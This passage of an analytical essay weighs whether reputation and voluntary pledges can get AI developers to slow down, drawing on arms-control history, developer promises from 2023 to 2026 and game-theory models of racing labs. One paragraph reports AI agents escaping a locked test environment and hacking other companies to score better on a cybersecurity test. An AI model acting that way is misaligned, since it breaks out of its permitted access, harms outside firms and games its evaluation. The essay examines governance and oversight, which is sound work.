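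Statistical studies, however, suggest that reputation matters. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) found that leaders who had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also explain why the sceptics could have missed this effect. Mercer and Press studied crises that had already begun, but a strong reputation may prevent a crisis from starting. Leaders may also infer a state's interests from its past actions. If so, it is misleading to treat interests and reputation as competing explanations.

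The statistical results could partly reflect weakness or instability, which may lead a state to back down or abandon an ally and also lead others to avoid or challenge it. Together, the studies make it likely that past conduct matters, but they leave the size of the effect uncertain. Gibler's result is the most relevant here because it concerns broken promises, though these were promises to help an ally rather than to show restraint toward a rival.

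#### Why a breach may not spread

George Downs and Michael Jones, in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), argue that a state has several reputations instead of one. If it breaks an environmental treaty because it cares little about the environment, its trading partners learn little about whether it will keep a trade agreement. A breach should damage its reputation elsewhere only if the same cause would also lead it to break other promises.

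The arms control record fits this argument fairly well. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The accusation was correct, as Soviet leaders admitted in 1989, but it did not stop the two countries from signing the INF Treaty. In January 1993, less than a year after Russia admitted to the secret biological programme, the United States and Russia signed both a new treaty on nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. By then, though, Russia had a new government, which may have made the old one's conduct seem less relevant.

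Iraq's arms control record counted against it in later assessments of its weapons. Between 1997 and 2002, American intelligence agencies repeatedly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, although they had little direct evidence. Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes so well that the lack of evidence did not reassure them. A developer with a record of concealing dangerous work could face the same problem, because even a clean inspection might look like successful deception.

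### What carries over to AI

These cases are too few to estimate the probability that an AI agreement would succeed, and they are not a random sample of possible agreements. Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because those treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. The naval and missile treaties may have lasted partly because governments chose to limit the weapons that were easiest to check. A high rate of compliance with easy agreements is weak evidence of how states would treat a harder one.

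The cases give better evidence about what can go wrong. An inspected state may fear what inspections will reveal, as Iraq did. Cheating may stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Other states may hesitate to respond to a violation they know about, and a state may leave an agreement that no longer suits it. These problems do not depend on the type of weapon, so an AI agreement would need to address each of them.

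#### Private firms and civilian uses

Computing clusters are easier to inspect than weapons factories because many belong to companies. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to be easier in a country with a free press, because much about the country is already public. Governments can open private plants to international inspectors, as they have done with chemical plants. But companies do not sign treaties, so each government would have to control its own companies, including any that did secret work for its armed forces.

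AI is harder to limit because it has valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1920s could have limited mechanised armies by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Spies could probably have verified such a ban, but the vehicles' civilian benefits would have been lost. Similarly, a cap on all advanced chips would be easier to verify than a rule about how people use them, but it would also restrict medicine, science and ordinary business.

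AI capabilities are also difficult to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials can count planes and missiles, while tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are supposed to. Two governments that agreed to keep their systems equally capable could still disagree about whether they had done so.

#### Speed

A battleship took years to build, which gave rivals time to notice and respond. AI capabilities can change greatly within months, and a developer can copy a finished model almost instantly. If a large stock of chips already exists, a prohibited training run could be much harder to catch in time than a new ship.

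Arms control agreements can take years to negotiate. The INF talks began in 1980 and took seven years, including a long break. In September 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that any replacement for New START would take a long time to negotiate (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). An AI agreement that took as long could set limits for systems that were already obsolete.

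#### Danger from a state's own technology

A state that cheats on an AI agreement could lose control of its own system, whereas cheating on a missile treaty mainly endangers the rival. This risk lowers the payoff from racing alone (T). Rendall and colleagues see it as the main difference from earlier arms races, where the familiar dangers were war and being overtaken.

Cooperation against a shared danger has partial precedents. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout over their own people too. They did not ban underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. Gan also mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In both cases the harm was measurable and there were alternatives, since states could still test underground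 and manufacturers could develop substitute chemicals. But AI developers disagree about how likely loss of control is, and a slightly less capable system may not be an acceptable substitute for one that wins the race.

The Soviet biological programme is a less encouraging precedent. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, so officials knew that their weapons could harm their own country. They concealed the accident and continued the programme for another decade.

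## What AI developers have done with promises to slow down

Governments usually limit weapons by treaty, but AI developers have so far relied on voluntary promises, most of which no court would enforce. Their record since 2023 therefore gives some idea of how well reputation alone gets developers to keep their promises.

### Earlier pledges

In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the major companies did, CBS News reports, and the letter's most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was founding a competing AI company at the time.

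That July, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments, which 16 companies had joined by 2024. They included testing systems before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

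These scores measure disclosure, so a company with strong but secret security could still get a zero. Rivals cannot see secret precautions either, so they cannot respond to them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that each would set its own limits for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the risks below those limits. The number of signatories later grew to 20, and by 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with a published policy of this kind.

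The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. None scored above a C+ overall, or above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute campaigns for a slowdown, so its grades are less neutral than a count of published policies.

OpenAI also promised in 2023 to spend a fifth of its secured computing power on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible for this work in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke the promise.

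### What developers offered in 2026

| Event | What developers offered | Condition | Who could check | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos remarks (January) | Support for a pause | Every company and country joins | Nobody | None |
| Anthropic's new policy (February) | No more promises to pause alone | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | A request for tools to slow down | Government support | Nothing to check | None |
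| Amodei's call (September) | Slower progress, and access for outside evaluators | None for access, wider coordination for the rest | Evaluators, for safety procedures and incidents | A damaging report |
| White House Accord (September) | Four layers of controls and audits | None | Auditors, with no duty to publish | No penalty |
| Paris Call (November) | Outside testing and incident alerts | Testing only "where appropriate" | Outside testers | No deadlines or common limits to breach |

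#### January and February

Hassabis would support a pause only if every company and country joined it, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. He said in a Davos conversation with Amodei, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass humans within a year or two, but wished it would take the five to ten years Hassabis predicted.

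When the interviewer suggested that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that foreign adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work it out.

Dario Amodei expected American companies to respond to each other's restraint with their own, but he saw no way to enforce restraint between the United States and China. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, calls even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue if every company in the democracies stopped.

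In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The change fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which Anthropic did not expect its rivals to stop. It also shows that Anthropic could drop the promise when it no longer wanted to keep it.

#### July and August

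On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a narrower pause that covered parts of OpenAI's frontier-model development.

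In August OpenAI also said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI made both announcements without waiting for a rival to slow down. But a company whose agents have just broken into other firms has legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, whatever it thinks about the race.

A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei and other senior figures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They explain that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards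 as automation accelerates*.

The signatories of the open letter by frontier lab employees did not promise to slow down. In its statement of support, OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

Fortune (2026) suggests that the cautious wording may reflect the political situation. In the two months before the letter, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. The government could therefore already restrict several companies at once. But a company can still develop its next system internally while a release is delayed.

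#### September to November

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. In a letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing that third parties could verify.

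On September 12, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. It would do this whether or not others followed.

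Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and offered evaluators access too. Musk also backed Amodei, whose company is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Rivals can learn more from the offer of access than from the endorsements, because a company that planned to hide dangerous work would lose more by letting evaluators in than an honest company would. But the offer concerned safety procedures and incidents, and set no limit on how fast Anthropic would improve its models.

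On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

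Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the developers who did could still point to large competitors outside the agreement.

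### What outsiders can check

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows how much an outside evaluator can learn. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

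METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This limits the value of a promise to stop at a danger threshold, because a developer that intends to keep the promise could still cross the threshold without noticing.

Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a rival that read only the public version would have been too confident in Anthropic's precautions.

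The review concerned risk and did not establish how fast Anthropic was developing its next models. An evaluator with an employee's access might find that out, but a company would have to agree to let the evaluator tell its competitors. Technical monitoring of computing power could provide some of the same information without relying on what the company reports.

Government reviews may not inform rivals either. The White House completed a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by its August 1 deadline but would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

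### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model of three competing labs to the White House Accord and concludes that the accord would not slow them down, because each lab gains by arriving earlier.

In the main example, finishing a month sooner raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent. Of that, 0.25 points come from getting the reward earlier, and 2.5 points come from the head start, which improves the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize.

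Against this, the lab weighs the danger its speed adds. Suppose danger is measured in points of accumulated hazard, each of which lowers everyone's chance of survival by about 1 percent. One lab's delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three, so a lab will slow down by a month only if

(hazard removed when all three delay) / 3 ≥ 2.75,

or if a month's delay by everyone would remove at least 8.25 points. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together and nobody's chance of winning changes. A delay is then worthwhile if it removes just 0.25 points.

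The accord changes neither the gain from a head start nor the share of the danger that each lab controls. Its audits could still make the race safer by leading labs to do more safety research. But if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common rule on speed would reduce it to 5.8 percent with 5 percent of computing power used for safety, and to 4.1 percent with 25 percent.

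The labs in this example take the extra computing power from their customers. They lose no revenue by doing so, because the model gives them no income from customers during the race. A real company would lose revenue, so it would probably offset less of the safety gain.

#### One lab slowing down alone

If one lab cuts its capability research almost to zero, the level that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is large, but only 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve.

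Under the model's formulas, the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. These figures provide a commercial justification for Anthropic's reluctance to stop alone, but they don't support the claim that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

#### How large a penalty would have to be

If all three labs promised to keep to the coordinated pace, each would still want to break the promise. Finishing a month sooner would raise a lab's payoff by 2.75 percent, while the extra danger would lower it by less than 0.1 percent. To deter even one month of cheating, the expected penalty would have to be about 2.7 percent of everything the lab hoped to gain, or more than $50 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. Embarrassment would come close to that only if it drove away a great many customers or investors.

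This calculation uses the same assumed scenario as Gan's other figures. In Gan's model, no lab can respond when another speeds up, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of renewed racing can replace an outside penalty. For that threat to work, each lab would need to know how fast the others were going, and the accord does not even require companies to publish their audits.

A common rule might also face legal obstacles. Gan notes that agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law, and the accord's plan for regular meetings to set safety standards may already raise this concern.

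### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

A similar programme in the chemical industry, Responsible Care, gives some evidence from outside the models. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded by requiring its members to adopt a set of safety and environmental principles. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored it.

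*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, with those of non-members from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to belong, and members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members. If anything, they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

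In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that plants owned by members raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants owned by other companies.

The White House Accord is stronger than early Responsible Care in that it calls for outside auditors, but there is less public data to check it against. American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, and those reports allowed researchers to discover that Responsible Care was not working. There is no comparable public record of how fast each AI developer is advancing or how much danger it creates, so a failed promise to slow down could go unnoticed for longer.

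### Whether a bad reputation costs anything

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its February decision to drop its promises to pause. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

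Developers have also lost staff. The Times of Israel reports in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called its safety culture "broken". In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged other safety-minded employees to leave.

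Coxon's resignation may have had some effect. Within days, during a surge of public and congressional anger, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and offering evaluators access. Berkowitz notes that the essay was not necessarily a direct response. OpenAI matched the offer the same day. The timing suggests that public pressure can make companies more open, though a serious security incident had also occurred two months earlier.

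Investors seem less troubled. In a leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, Basu writes, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On the same day, it launched products designed to make AI more independent, and The New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings before the July breach.

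One possible sign of an effect on customers is that OpenAI's annualised revenue, about $50 billion at the end of November, had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled. Even if it has, customers may have left for better or cheaper models rather than because of safety. The figures also come too soon after the resignations and the November statement to show whether hiring will suffer.

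Another difficulty is that customers and employees who leave one frontier developer often move to another. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before leaving the industry. If critics consider all the leading companies unsafe, a bad reputation puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

### What the record says about motives

Developers have consistently said they prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race (R > P). Their actions since then don't show whether they mean it, because a company that expected its rivals to race would keep developing at full speed whether or not it meant what it said.

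Companies' requests to governments are slightly more informative. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China, and for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. The chip ban would slow only Anthropic's foreign competitors, so a company that wanted to win would support it too. The testing law could block Anthropic's own models, so supporting it is a more convincing sign that the company would accept limits.

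Critics see a commercial motive in both. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that what Amodei argued for would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A testing law could favour large companies that can easily afford to comply, even if it sometimes blocked their models. Anthropic could want both safer development and a protected market.

A better test would be whether a company takes a step that lowers its chance of winning and does not also protect it from lawsuits, regulation or competitors. OpenAI's July pause followed a security breach, and its August slowdown responded to a specific danger in one model, so neither fully meets that test. Anthropic's original promise to pause unilaterally came closer, but the company withdrew it.

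### Whether the United States and China are racing

The companies' main reason for not slowing down is that China would continue. The US government gives the same reason. Axios quoted the Treasury as answering, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge finds little evidence that China's government is racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. He says its policy has concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. He argues that American companies and officials who declare a race may start one by convincing China that it has to compete.

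Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor is racing to artificial general intelligence only if it develops AI mainly to get there before its competitors. A race also needs a finish line. Countries all want larger economies, for example, but nobody speaks of a race to a particular level of national output. In 2025, they did not think a race had begun by this definition, although the rhetoric was moving in that direction.

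American policy since then gives mixed evidence on whether the government is racing to build general intelligence first. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government declared that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). But dominance could mean selling the most chips and software, which does not require building general intelligence first. At Davos in January, Amodei objected that the United States was selling advanced chips to China to tie it to American suppliers. A government that mainly wanted to reach general intelligence before China would be unlikely to sell it those chips.

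Evidence from China is also mixed. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. But the next month Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was working towards superintelligence, and the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek has long described general intelligence as its goal. Companies can race without instructions from their government, but Beijing would have more reason to restrain them if it had not made winning a national aim.

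If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American developers may be refusing to slow down because of a mistaken belief about China. In an assurance game, that belief is enough to keep both sides racing. But his evidence does not show that China would agree to a pause. A government mainly interested in applying AI would lose less from a limit on the most advanced systems, but might still reject one that preserved an American lead.
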